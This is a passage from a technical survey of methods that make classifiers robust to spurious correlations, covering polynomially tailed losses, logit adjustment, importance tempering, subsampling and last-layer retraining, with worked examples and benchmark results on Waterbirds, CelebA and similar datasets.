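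A second option is worst-class accuracy, which needs only the ordinary labels. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found it "surprisingly effective" in *Change is Hard*, which compared 20 methods on 12 datasets. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) also uses it when no group labels are available. It works best if the neglected group belongs to a neglected class, as blond men do in CelebA. Seven of the datasets in *Change is Hard* have imbalanced classes, but only four have spurious correlations.

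Worst-class accuracy can miss a shortcut that works equally well in every class. On validation data with the Waterbirds training proportions, the background-only classifier is 95% accurate for both waterbirds and landbirds. The bird-based classifier is 90% accurate for both, so selecting by worst-class accuracy would wrongly favour the background-only classifier.

A third option is to estimate worst-group accuracy from inferred groups. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses this estimate to stop training early and to decide how many rounds of its method to run. It stops adding rounds when the estimate falls below the previous best by more than chance would explain. On one dataset, UMNIST, the estimate became worse at ranking epochs by their true worst-group accuracy, but the selected model still reached 93.7% accuracy on the worst group. Because the estimate depends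 on how the model divides the data, it may miss a group that the model has not separated.

Published comparisons often leave this problem out. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) includes several methods that train without group labels, but selects the best checkpoint (saved version of the network) for every method by worst-group accuracy. The methods can then be compared fairly, but a practitioner without group labels cannot tell from the results what accuracy to expect.

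## Loss functions that keep the effect of weights

Regularisation and early stopping preserve the effect of weights by preventing a perfect fit. Changing the loss can instead let the weights influence a network that fits every training example. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues attribute the failure of importance weighting to the exponential tail of the cross-entropy loss rather than to overparameterisation.

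With an exponential tail, a weight $w$ only subtracts the constant $\log w$ from the margin, and this constant becomes negligible as margins grow. With a polynomial tail, the weight divides the margin instead:

$$w\,m^{-\alpha} = \left(\frac{m}{w^{1/\alpha}}\right)^{-\alpha}.$$

On Waterbirds, inverse-frequency weights with $\alpha = 1$ have the same effect as dividing the margin of a waterbird on land by 62 relative to the margin of a landbird on land. The factor is the same whether margins are around 5 or around 500.

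The loss $m^{-\alpha}$ makes no sense for zero or negative margins, so Wang and colleagues use it only for the tail:

$$\ell_{\alpha,\beta}(m) = \begin{cases} \ell_{\mathrm{left}}(m) & \text{if } m < \beta,\\[4pt] \dfrac{1}{[m-(\beta-1)]^{\alpha}} & \text{if } m \ge \beta. \end{cases}$$

The parameter $\beta$ is the margin at which the tail begins, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the loss falls from there. Below $\beta$, the function can be any suitable loss, such as a rescaled logistic loss. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, the loss at a margin of 5 is 0.2, compared with less than 0.01 for the logistic loss.

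### The two-point example with a polynomial tail

The earlier example had training points $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, both with the label +1, and weights of 10 and 1. With the exponential loss, the ratio between the two coordinates of the classifier drifted back to 1. With the loss $m^{-\alpha}$, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{d\theta_1}{dt} = 10\,\alpha\,\theta_1^{-(\alpha+1)}, \qquad \frac{d\theta_2}{dt} = \alpha\,\theta_2^{-(\alpha+1)}.$$

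Multiplying the first equation by $\theta_1^{\alpha+1}$ shows that $\theta_1^{\alpha+2}$ grows at a constant rate. The same holds for $\theta_2^{\alpha+2}$, at a tenth of that rate, so

$$\frac{\theta_1}{\theta_2} \to 10^{1/(\alpha+2)}.$$

For $\alpha = 1$, the ratio converges to about 2.15. If both coordinates start at 1, the ratio is 1.98 at time 1 and 2.15 by time 100. The new input $(-1,\ 1.4)$, which eventually changed its label under the exponential loss, keeps the label −1 permanently. A larger $\alpha$ weakens the effect of the weights. The limit is 1.78 for $\alpha = 2$ and 1.47 for $\alpha = 4$, and it approaches 1, the ratio for the max-margin solution, as $\alpha$ grows.

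Wang and colleagues prove the general result for linear models on separable data. If the step size is small enough, the direction of the parameters converges to

$$\hat\theta_\alpha = \arg\min_{\|\theta\|=1}\ \sum_{i} \frac{w_i}{(y_i\, x_i\cdot\theta)^{\alpha}},$$

where the minimum is over directions that classify every training example correctly. This limit depends on the weights but not on the starting point, $\beta$ or $\ell_{\mathrm{left}}$.

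### Larger weights than the classical ones

A weight of 10 produces a margin ratio of only 2.15 in the example, and a ratio of 10 would require a weight of 1,000. Wang and colleagues find the same cubic relation in a theorem about class imbalance. Their two classes form clusters whose centres are perpendicular vectors of equal length $\|\mu\|$. The majority class has $\tau$ times as many training examples as the minority class, but the classes are equally common at test time. The theorem requires $\|\mu\|^2$ to be at least a large constant times $n^2\log n$, and the number of dimensions $d$ at least a large constant times $n\|\mu\|^2$.

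For $\alpha = 1$ and a minority weight between $\tau^3/2$ and $2\tau^3$, the test error is then, with high probability, at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{c\,n\,\|\mu\|^4}{\tau\, d}\right)$$

for some constant $c$. In the same setting with Gaussian noise, the max-margin classifier has a test error of at least 1/8 if the imbalance is severe enough. Both results can apply at once, so there are cases in which the first error goes to zero as $d$ grows while the second does not.

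The cube comes from the same calculation as in the two-point example. In so many dimensions, the training inputs are nearly perpendicular, and an example with weight $w$ contributes about $w^{1/3}$ times as much to the parameters as one with weight 1. The majority class has $\tau$ times as many examples, so the classes balance when $w^{1/3} = \tau$. For other values of $\alpha$, the same reasoning gives a weight of $\tau^{\alpha+2}$. Shimodaira's exponents, which are at most 1, change the weights in the opposite direction.

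The theorem is about a rare class and includes no spurious feature. It shows that weights can correct an imbalance in an overparameterised model, but not that they make the model rely on a core feature rather than a shortcut.

### Experiments without regularisation

Wang and colleagues tested the loss in networks trained on 5,000 cat and 500 dog images from CIFAR-10, and on a 2% sample of the CelebA training set, which left only 33 images in the smallest group. They trained without regularisation until the networks had fitted all the training data, and repeated each experiment ten times. The table shows average accuracy on test sets with equal numbers from each class or group. For the "enlarged" rows, they raised the classical weights to the highest power that still allowed stable training, which was 2 for CelebA and 3/2 for cats and dogs.

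| Dataset | Weights | Cross-entropy | Polynomial tail ($\alpha = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA sample | None | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| | Classical | 79.3% | 80.7% |
| | Enlarged | 78.7% | 82.7% |
| Cats and dogs | None | 60.5% | 56.4% |
| | Classical | 57.8% | 60.4% |
| | Enlarged | 57.4% | 63.0% |

Weights clearly improved accuracy with the polynomially tailed loss but not with cross-entropy. However, the polynomially tailed loss was less accurate than cross-entropy when neither was weighted. With classical weights, it was only 1 point better than unweighted cross-entropy on CelebA and no better on cats and dogs. The larger gains, of 3.1 and 2.5 points, came from the enlarged weights.

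The theory requires a convex and differentiable loss, and the loss in these experiments does not quite meet that requirement. Its slope jumps from −0.86 to −1 at a margin of 1, where the logistic part meets the tail. This probably matters little, since the part below $\beta$ has no effect on the limit in linear models.

Early stopping at the best weighted validation accuracy brought cross-entropy with classical weights to 84.9% on CelebA, higher than any figure in the table, and to 62.5% on cats and dogs, within a point of the table's best. It also helped the polynomial tail, which reached 85.9% on CelebA with enlarged weights.

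Worst-group accuracy on the CelebA sample was much lower than the averages. For networks that fitted all the training data, it was 43.1% with cross-entropy, with or without weights, and 53.3% with the polynomial tail after tuning. Combining each loss with group DRO raised these figures to 60.4% and 66.5%. Discarding images until all groups were the same size gave 72.1% with ordinary cross-entropy, but that figure is very uncertain because its standard error is 8.6 points.

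### Additive logit adjustment

Other methods keep the exponential tail and change the *logits*, the outputs for each class that a network converts into probabilities. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) reviews the derivation of *logit adjustment*, which Menon and colleagues proposed in 2021. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a label given an input is proportional to the label's frequency times the probability of the input given the label. Dividing by the frequency removes the effect of class imbalance, and dividing a probability means subtracting a logarithm from the logit:

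$$z_y^{\mathrm{bal}}(x) = z_y(x) - \log \pi_y,$$

where $\pi_y$ is the share of class $y$ in the training data. Suppose two classes make up 90% and 10% of the data, and a network gives them probabilities of 80% and 20% for some image. Dividing by the class shares and rescaling gives 31% and 69%, so the predicted label changes.

One can also build the adjustment into training, by adding $\log \pi_y$ to the logits inside the loss and leaving it out at test time. The network must then produce a larger logit for a rare class to reach the same loss. The *label-distribution-aware margin loss* of Cao and colleagues (2019) also requires larger margins for rare classes. According to *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023), these margins are inversely proportional to the fourth root of class frequency, so a class that is 100 times rarer gets a margin about 3.2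 times as large.

For two classes, an additive adjustment $\iota$ changes the logistic loss to $\log(1 + e^{\iota}e^{-m})$. When the margin $m$ is large, this is almost exactly $e^{\iota}e^{-m}$, the loss of an example with an importance weight of $e^{\iota}$. In a linear model, the adjustment therefore loses its influence just as a weight does.

### Multiplicative adjustment and the vector-scaling loss

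The *class-dependent temperature loss*, which Ye and colleagues proposed in 2020, multiplies the logits by a factor for each class. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, combine this factor with the additive term and an ordinary weight in the *vector-scaling loss*. For two classes it is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{VS}} = \omega_y \log\left(1 + e^{\iota_y}\, e^{-\Delta_y m}\right),$$

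where $\omega_y$ is the weight, $\iota_y$ the additive term and $\Delta_y$ the multiplicative factor for class $y$.

For large margins, the loss is about $\omega_y e^{\iota_y} e^{-\Delta_y m}$, a weighted exponential loss in $\Delta_y m$. Training a linear model therefore ends up maximising the smallest $\Delta_y m$ instead of the smallest $m$, and the weight $\omega_y$ and the additive term $\iota_y$ do not affect this solution. An example with a factor $\Delta_y$ of ½ needs twice the margin of an example with a factor of 1.

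Kini and colleagues state the result in terms of the *support vector machine*, another name for the max-margin classifier. Its cost-sensitive version finds the shortest parameter vector that gives minority examples a margin of at least $\delta$ and majority examples a margin of at least 1. Kini and colleagues minimise the vector-scaling loss over parameter vectors up to a given length and prove that, as this limit grows, the direction of the best solution converges to that of the cost-sensitive machine with $\delta = \Delta_{\mathrm{maj}}/\Delta_{\min}$, for any positive weights and any additive terms. They also prove a version for gradient flow. Both results assume separable data.

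In the two-point example, let the first point have a factor of ½ and the second a factor of 1, with no weights and the exponential loss. Under gradient flow from zero, $\theta_1 = 2\log(1+t/4)$ and $\theta_2 = \log(1+t)$. An additive term of $\log 10$ on the first point changes its coordinate to $\theta_1 = 2\log(1+2.5t)$. The ratio $\theta_1/\theta_2$ develops as follows:

| Time | Multiplicative factor only | With additive term |
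|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 3.61 |
| 100 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| 10,000 | 1.70 | 2.20 |
| Limit | 2 | 2 |

Without the additive term, the point that should end up with the larger margin has the smaller one until time 8, because the multiplicative factor also shrinks the gradient. When the outputs are zero, a factor of ½ has the same effect as an importance weight of ½. Kini and colleagues therefore recommend the additive term to speed up early training and the multiplicative factor to determine the final solution.

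They observed this pattern in a network trained on a version of CIFAR-10 whose classes differed in size by a factor of up to 100. After 200 epochs, training accuracy was about 93% with the multiplicative factor alone and 97% with both adjustments. After 300 epochs, test accuracy was nearly the same in the two cases.

Other results fit the linear theory less well. Kini and colleagues compared tuned versions of the losses on four imbalanced datasets, and the additive adjustment beat the multiplicative one on all four. On a version of CIFAR-10 with five small classes, the additive adjustment reached 78.2% accuracy and the multiplicative one 73.3%. They tuned on the test set, so these figures are probably somewhat optimistic. But Wang and colleagues used a separate validation set and trained until the networks fitted all the data. They also found a clear advantage for the additive adjustment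 on cats and dogs (66.9% against 60.2%).

A plausible reason is that the networks were still far from the limit. The best additive term for cats and dogs was $3\log 10 \approx 6.9$, which corresponds to an importance weight of 1,000 at large margins. Actually weighting the loss by 1,000 would multiply the gradient of every misclassified dog by 1,000 and make training unstable. The additive term never raises the gradient with respect to the margin above 1, but keeps it high until the margin approaches 6.9.

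The multiplicative factor may have no effect when the classes overlap. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Ultra-imbalanced classification guided by statistical information*, simulated a rare class with 200 examples and a common one with 100,000, drawn from overlapping clusters. The vector-scaling loss with a constant factor gave the same linear classifier as cross-entropy.

### Adjustments for groups

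Adjusting by class is not enough for spurious correlations. As *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out, logit adjustment assumes that the inputs within each class have the same distribution in training and test data. This is false if the proportion of waterbirds on land changes. Kini and colleagues therefore give each group its own parameters, with a multiplicative factor of

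$$\Delta_g = \left(\frac{n_g}{n_{\max}}\right)^{\gamma},$$

where $n_{\max}$ is the size of the largest group. They set $\gamma = 0.3$ without tuning it. Waterbirds on land then have a factor of 0.29, so their margins should be about 3.5 times those of landbirds on land.

The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after 300 epochs, averaged over ten runs.

| Adjustment | Without DRO | With group DRO |
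|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy) | 68.1% | 75.2% |
| Additive | 70.1% | 74.3% |
| Multiplicative | 75.4% | 79.9% |
| Both | 76.7% | 78.9% |

Here the results agree with the linear theory, since the multiplicative factor gives most of the improvement and the additive term makes little difference. The adjustments also improve group DRO, which suggests that they do something different from shifting weight between groups. All eight figures are still below the 84.6% that Sagawa and colleagues reached on the same dataset with group DRO and a strong L2 penalty.

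### Importance tempering

Lu, Izzo and colleagues (2022), in *Importance Tempering*, study the multiplicative factor in nonlinear networks. Their loss for an example in group $g$ is $e^{-f_g m}$, where a smaller $f_g$ demands a larger margin. For homogeneous networks under gradient flow, they prove that once the average loss falls below $1/n$, the parameters can only converge to directions that satisfy the first-order optimality conditions of the problem

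$$\min_\theta \|\theta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad m_i \ge \frac{1}{f_{g_i}} \ \text{ for every } i.$$

Such a solution need not be the shortest vector, but the margins it must achieve do depend on the group.

Larger margins make it more expensive to memorise minority examples. The earlier calculation for Sagawa and colleagues' simulated data, with 2,700 majority and 300 minority examples, shows how this changes the solution. Suppose minority examples need a margin of $\lambda$ instead of 1. The shortest separating vector then has these approximate properties:

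| Minority margin $\lambda$ | Core coefficient | Spurious coefficient | Minority error | Majority error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 58% | 1% |
| 3 | 1.12 | 0.35 | 25% | 9% |
| 5.2 | 1.74 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10 | 3.09 | −0.78 | 11% | 23% |

At $\lambda = 5.2$, the model does not use the spurious feature. At larger values, it uses the feature in reverse and makes most of its mistakes on the majority group.

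For class imbalance, Lu and colleagues derive an error bound that is lowest when $f_g$ is proportional to the square root of class size, and their experiments on CIFAR-10 agree with this. In the simulated data, the same rule would give $\lambda = 3$, which is too small. Lu and colleagues note that the best value for spurious correlations depends on group sizes and also on how informative the core feature is and how easy it is to learn.

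On the standard benchmarks, they report worst-group accuracies of 89.1% on CelebA, 88.7% on Waterbirds and 75.9% on MultiNLI without a strong penalty. Their ERM baseline figures match those of Sagawa and colleagues' fully trained networks, but their group DRO figures (88.3%, 86.0% and 77.7%) match those of the early-stopped ones. The fairer comparison is with group DRO, which tempering slightly outperformed on CelebA and Waterbirds but slightly underperformed on MultiNLI.

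Lu and colleagues also trained networks of different widths on CelebA. The best worst-group accuracy was 85.0% with importance weighting, at a width of 20, and 86.7% with tempering, at a width of 100, the largest they tried. They conclude that overparameterisation itself does not make networks rely on spurious features. But they stopped each run at the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy, so the experiment is weak evidence about networks that have fitted all their training data.

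### Additive correction with inferred groups

*Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applies additive adjustment without group labels. As in Learning from Failure, the method trains a deliberately biased network alongside the main one. It uses the biased network's predictions as estimates of the spurious attribute, and from these estimates how common each group is. During training, it adds the logarithm of the estimated group frequency to the main network's logits. With the true frequencies, a waterbird on land would need a logit advantage 4.1 larger than without the correction.

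On bFFHQ, a set of faces in which gender is a shortcut for age, training with this loss gave a minority accuracy of 66.5%, compared with 62.2% for Learning from Failure, which weights the loss instead. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the full method reached worst-group accuracies of 90.5% and 88.1%. The full method also blends minority images with majority images of the same class, so these two results cannot be attributed to the loss alone.

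Liu, Zhang and colleagues argue that their correction counters geometric skew because it requires larger margins for minority examples. In a linear model, this effect would disappear with enough training. In their Waterbirds network, minority examples had larger margins than majority examples, so the effect evidently lasted until the end of training.

### Tuning the new parameters

These losses avoid the search for a penalty or stopping time, but they have other parameters to tune. On cats and dogs, Wang and colleagues tried 25 combinations of $\alpha$ and the exponent for the weights. The best combination, $\alpha = 2$ with cubed weights, raised accuracy from 63.0% to 67.3%. The stated gain from the polynomial tail was 2 to 3 points in the abstract of an earlier version of the paper and up to 9 in the later abstract.

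The vector-scaling loss was even more sensitive to its settings. With settings around the range that Kini and colleagues recommend, it reached only 58.6%, less than plain cross-entropy. A wider search raised it to 69.3%, the best result of any method on that dataset. The best settings for the polynomial tail and all the logit adjustments included a value at the upper edge of the search range, so larger values might have changed the ranking.

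## Subsampling and last-layer retraining

Deleting a training example can have a lasting effect even when reweighting it does not, because the network no longer has to fit that example. *Subsampling* discards random examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size, then trains with ERM on the rest.

In the simulated data of Sagawa and colleagues (2020), a model that used only the spurious feature had to memorise 300 of the 3,000 examples, while one that used only the core feature had to memorise about 480. Subsampling keeps the 300 minority examples and 300 majority examples. A model that uses only the spurious feature still has to memorise 300 examples, but one that uses only the core feature now has to memorise about 95.

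The shortest separating vector for the 600 balanced examples does not use the spurious feature, so the error is 16% in every group, instead of 58% on minority examples.

Sagawa and colleagues found the same effect in their experiments on model size. Subsampling left 5,548 images in CelebA, or 3.4% of the training set, and 224 in Waterbirds, just under 5%. After subsampling, larger models had lower worst-group error as well as lower average error on both datasets and in the simulation.

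On CelebA, a large network trained on the 3.4% subsample had a worst-group error of 15.1%. The best small network trained on all the data with group weights had 25.6%, and large networks trained with group weights had over 60%. The subsampled network's average error was also slightly lower than the small network's, at 11.1% against 11.3%.

### The most extreme examples

The max-margin boundary depends on the most extreme examples in each group, and a larger group usually contains more extreme ones. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions, balancing lowers the worst-group error of max-margin classifiers if the noise has *heavy tails*, meaning that values far from the average are fairly common.

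A one-dimensional example shows why the tails matter. Suppose two groups with different labels have their centres at −40 and 40, and the chance that an example lies more than $x$ from its centre towards the other group is $1/x^2$. In a group of 3,498 examples, the most extreme one is typically about 59 from the centre. In a group of 56, it is about 7.5 from the centre. The max-margin boundary lies halfway between these two examples, at about 26, which is much closer to the small group, so about 0.5% of new examples from that group fall on the wrong side. If both groups have 56 examples, the boundary is typically near zero and the error rate is about 0.06%.

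With normally distributed noise, the two groups' extremes are about 3.4 and 2.1 standard deviations from their centres. This difference is much smaller and shrinks further as both groups grow, so discarding data corrects less. The geometric skew that Nagarajan and colleagues described arises in a similar way.

### Balanced subsets compared with group DRO

Idrissi and colleagues compared subsampling with more elaborate methods in their tuned experiments. The table shows worst-group accuracy. The last column averages it over the four datasets under weak regularisation only, with a small L2 penalty and no early stopping.

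| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 64.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% | 64.2% |
| Class subsampling | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% | 61.1% |
| Group-balanced sampling | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% | 66.4% |
| Group subsampling | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% | 77.3% |
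| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 70.2% |

With full tuning, group subsampling did about as well as group-balanced sampling and slightly worse than group DRO. Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling averaged 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%.

The last column matters more for the theory. Without strong regularisation, group-balanced sampling lost 12 points and was only 2 points better than ERM, while group subsampling lost 1.5. This is expected if balanced sampling needs regularisation to have an effect and deletion does not. Deleting examples is not enough alone, since class subsampling lost 8.5 points. Class subsampling leaves the correlation between label and shortcut in place, and Idrissi and colleagues suspect that it often discards the few minority examples.

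The best settings on Waterbirds follow the same pattern. Group-balanced sampling did best after 3 epochs with the strongest penalty in the search, while subsampling did best after about 175 epochs with a penalty 100 times weaker. A subsampled epoch contains only 224 images, so the subsampling run processed about 2.7 times as many images in total as the group-balanced run. Repeating each image about 175 times evidently did little harm once the groups were balanced.

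Idrissi and colleagues also suggest that early-stopped balanced sampling works partly because it resembles subsampling. A short run draws every minority image many times but misses much of the majority. They calculate that their best CelebA run, which they say stopped after 3 epochs, had used only 44% of the majority images. However, if an epoch has as many draws as the training set has images, their formula gives 44% after one epoch and 83% after three. Their table of settings puts the best run at about 6 epochs, when it would have used 97%. The resemblance therefore explains little of the CelebA result.

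### The cost of discarding data

The size of a balanced dataset is the number of groups times the size of the smallest group. Training on this smaller dataset is fast, and Idrissi and colleagues report 5 minutes per epoch for group subsampling, compared with 39 for group DRO. But a single rare group limits how much of the data a researcher can use.

On MultiNLI, the smallest of the six groups has 1,521 sentence pairs, so the balanced set has 9,126 pairs, or 4.4% of the data. Balancing therefore discards 96% of the pairs, a large loss of data for removing such a weak shortcut. Idrissi and colleagues give this as a likely reason why group DRO, which uses every pair, did 9 points better.

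Balancing the groups discards much more data as the number of shortcuts grows. Suppose the Waterbirds images contained a second shortcut that matched the label 95% of the time, independently of the background. There would be eight groups, and only about 3 of the 56 waterbirds on land would contradict both shortcuts, so the balanced dataset would have about 24 images.

### Choosing which examples to keep

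Random deletion also ignores how useful each example is, and it requires group labels. Fazla and Hashemi select a subset without them:

1. Train a deliberately biased network by increasing the weights of the examples with the lowest loss after each epoch, then freeze it.
2. Train a second network with the logarithm of the first network's probabilities added to its outputs, as in additive logit correction. The second network then has little to gain from the shortcut.
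3. Average each example's loss over training, separately for the two networks. A high average in the biased network suggests that the shortcut contradicts the label. A high average in the second suggests that the core feature is difficult to learn.
4. Cluster the examples by their losses in the biased network. Keep the high-loss cluster, or a random part of it if it exceeds the intended size, and fill any remaining places from the low-loss cluster.

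For larger subsets, the last step selects the low-loss examples whose core features are easiest. This removes examples with an easy shortcut and a difficult core feature, which Fazla and Hashemi regard as the main source of the bias. For small subsets, it samples evenly across levels of difficulty to keep the data varied.

The two networks are needed because a single difficulty score mostly reflects the shortcut. Keeping the 10% of images with the highest EL2N score, a common measure of difficulty, gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% on Waterbirds but only 28.5% on UrbanCars-B, which has two shortcuts. A random selection gave 51.1% on UrbanCars-B.

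The table compares subsets containing 10% of the training data. All networks used ERM with balanced classes, and the figures are worst-group accuracies.

| Dataset | All data | Random 10% | 10% balanced with true groups | Fazla and Hashemi's 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 62.2% | 92.7% | 91.9% |
| Coloured digits | 56.6% | 1.8% | 71.7% | 83.4% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 73.2% | 66.0% | 70.1% | 79.4% |
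| UrbanCars-B | 66.0% | 51.1% | 84.0% | 84.3% |

Random deletion made every result worse, so a smaller dataset does not help by itself. On Waterbirds, 10% of the data is about 480 images, enough to include all 240 minority images and 240 from the majority.

The selected subset raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 10.8 points, although the paper's text gives the gain as 11.33 in one place and 10.44 in another. Average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. The method's lead over group DRO on this dataset, which Fazla and Hashemi stress, is half a point, less than the reported variation between runs. Its advantage over using true groups on the coloured digits is also uncertain, because the result with true groups had a standard deviation of almost 14 points.

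### Deep feature reweighting

Subsampling discards thousands of images that could help a network learn what birds look like, even if their backgrounds are misleading. Last-layer retraining uses all the images to learn features and a small balanced set to learn how to combine them. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that retraining the last layer is enough because ERM networks already learn the core features. The problem is mostly that the last layer gives the spurious features too much weight.

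Their method, *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), works as follows on Waterbirds:

1. Train a network on the full training set with ERM.
2. Remove the last layer and freeze everything else. A ResNet-50 then turns each image into 2,048 numbers, its features.
3. Take held-out images with group labels and discard random ones until the groups are equal. The validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, so four equal groups make 532 images.
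4. Fit a logistic regression to the features of these images, with an L1 penalty. This penalises the absolute values of the coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero.
5. Repeat the last two steps with other random subsets and average the coefficients. Since the features stay the same, this is equivalent to averaging the outputs of the separate classifiers.

The new layer has almost four times as many features as training images, so without a penalty it could probably fit all 532 images perfectly. The penalty limits this, and averaging makes the result less dependent on which images are randomly selected. Even a perfect fit would not restore the original problem, because the background carries no information about the label in a balanced set.

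Fazla and Hashemi list a worst-group accuracy of 92.1% and an average accuracy of 96.7% for DFR on Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% and 93.5% for group DRO. The DFR result supports the claim that ERM networks learn core features. If the features described only the background, the classifier could not distinguish waterbirds on land from landbirds on land, and its worst-group accuracy could not exceed 50%.

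Kirichenko and colleagues also retrained the last layer of large networks trained on ImageNet. This took only minutes on a single graphics processor and reduced the networks' reliance on backgrounds and textures.

### Why the images must be new to the network

Retraining the last layer on a balanced subset of the original training images would have much less error to correct. The ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues (2019) classified all 56 training images of waterbirds on land correctly, so the loss on a balanced subset of 224 images would already be close to zero. The features of these images also include details specific to each image that the network used to memorise it, so they appear to identify a waterbird on land much more reliably than the features of a new image do.

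If the same network matched its test accuracy in each group, it would misclassify about 88 of the 532 balanced held-out images, 81 of them from the minority groups. The new layer can reduce these errors by relying less on the background. Group weights could also influence the new layer, provided that the penalty prevents a perfect fit.

Another way to get features without memorised details is to use a network that has never been trained on the dataset. Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026), in *A²*, applied DFR to DINOv2, a family of image networks trained on unlabelled pictures. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.4% with 21 million parameters, 94.0% with 86 million and 96.4% with 1.1 billion. Ordinary logistic regression on the same features reached 72.7% with the smallest network and 92.8% with the largest. Balancing added 18 points for the smallest network but only 4 for the largest,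 presumably because the larger network represents the birds better.

### Correcting an overparameterised network after training

Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, had already used this kind of correction to ask whether large models inevitably fail on the worst group. Their slides show that in ordinary ERM networks, images from the same group lie fairly close together in a plot of the learned features, and the outputs shift consistently from group to group. Menon and colleagues therefore propose either retraining the last layer, for example on a subsampled dataset, or changing only the decision threshold.

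The threshold correction is the simpler of the two. Suppose the bird changes the output by 1 in the direction of the correct label, and the background adds 2 if it is water and subtracts 2 if it is land. A waterbird on land then gets an output of −1, and a threshold of zero labels it a landbird. With a threshold of 2 for water backgrounds and −2 for land, the classifier gets all four groups right. However, this correction requires knowing the background of every new image, whereas a retrained last layer doesn't need that information after training.

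With these corrections, Menon and colleagues found that larger models could improve both average and worst-group performance. Sagawa and colleagues reached the same conclusion with subsampling. Model size is harmful when the correlation is left uncorrected, and researchers can correct it in either the data or the last layer.

### Missing features and small groups

Last-layer retraining cannot recover information that the frozen layers have discarded. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes lose important attributes before the last layer. They instead retrain a classifier on features selected from all layers, and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

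The held-out set must also contain enough minority examples. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, tested DFR with only 1,000 images and a correlation of 0.96 between label and shortcut. In one dataset, the label depended on the brightness of a small square, and the shortcut was the brightness of the background. DFR raised the average accuracy over the four groups only from 51.1% to 52.1%. On tissue images where the hospital was the shortcut, DFR raised this average from 55.3% to 71.9%.

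DFR improved with more images, so at least part of the problem was sample size rather than a lack of core features. Bender and colleagues' own method reached 94.5% and 78.7% on these two datasets. It generates altered images and asks a teacher, either a person or another model, whether the relevant feature has changed. In most of their experiments, the teacher was a model trained on data without the artificial correlation, which a practitioner would rarely have. But generated images can fill an empty minority group, where DFR and subsampling have no examples to use.

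Bender and colleagues also argue that DFR performs poorly when there are several shortcuts because the groups become too small, but they did not test this. Other results are mixed. On UrbanCars-B, Fazla and Hashemi measured 77.5% for DFR, compared with 71.3% for group DRO and 84.3% for their own subset.

DFR also requires group labels, though only for the held-out images. On Waterbirds, that means labelling the backgrounds of about 1,200 validation images instead of 4,795 training images. Tuning other methods by worst-group validation accuracy requires the same labels.

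### Deep Attention Reweighting

Even when the core information reaches the last layer, it may be mixed with information about the background. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) traces this to *global average pooling*, the step in many image networks that produces the final features. Before this step, each feature has a value for every region of the image, and pooling replaces these values with their average. If a feature responds to webbed feet in one region and to waves in another, the average no longer shows which of the two was present.

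Chew and Wang measure the mixing by swapping parts of an image. Let $E_{\mathrm{core}}$ be the change in a network's output when the core part of the image is replaced with that of another image, and $E_{\mathrm{spu}}$ the change when the spurious part is replaced. The *core effect percentage* is the average of

$$\frac{E_{\mathrm{core}}}{E_{\mathrm{core}} + E_{\mathrm{spu}}} \times 100\%.$$

They applied this to Dominoes, a dataset in which each image combines an everyday picture, which determines the label, with a handwritten digit, which acts as the shortcut. Individual regions of the feature maps mostly responded to either the picture or the digit, with values near 0% or 100%. After pooling, most features depended on both. The core effect percentage of the final output was 69.9% for ERM and 81.6% for DFR, compared with 95.6% for a network trained on data without the shortcut.

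A linear layer can sometimes recover the core signal from features that mix it with the spurious signal. Suppose one feature is the core signal plus the spurious signal, and another is the core signal plus twice the spurious signal. Twice the first minus the second cancels the spurious signal, but it also amplifies noise. If both signals are +1 or −1 and each feature has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the sign of the combination disagrees with the core signal 19% of the time, compared with 2% for a pure core feature with the same noise.

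Deep Attention Reweighting (DAR) replaces the plain average with a weighted one. If $A_j(h,w)$ is the value of feature $j$ at row $h$ and column $w$, the pooled feature is

$$h_j = \sum_{h,w} a_j(h,w)\,A_j(h,w),$$

where a small attention module computes the weights $a_j(h,w)$ separately for each image. Global average pooling is the special case in which all the weights are equal. Chew and Wang train the attention module and the last layer together on a small balanced dataset and leave the rest of the network frozen. On Dominoes, this raised the core effect percentage to 95.2%. Retraining the last convolutional layer along with the classifier reached only 85.7%, even though it adjusts more parameters, so extra capacity does not explain the gain.

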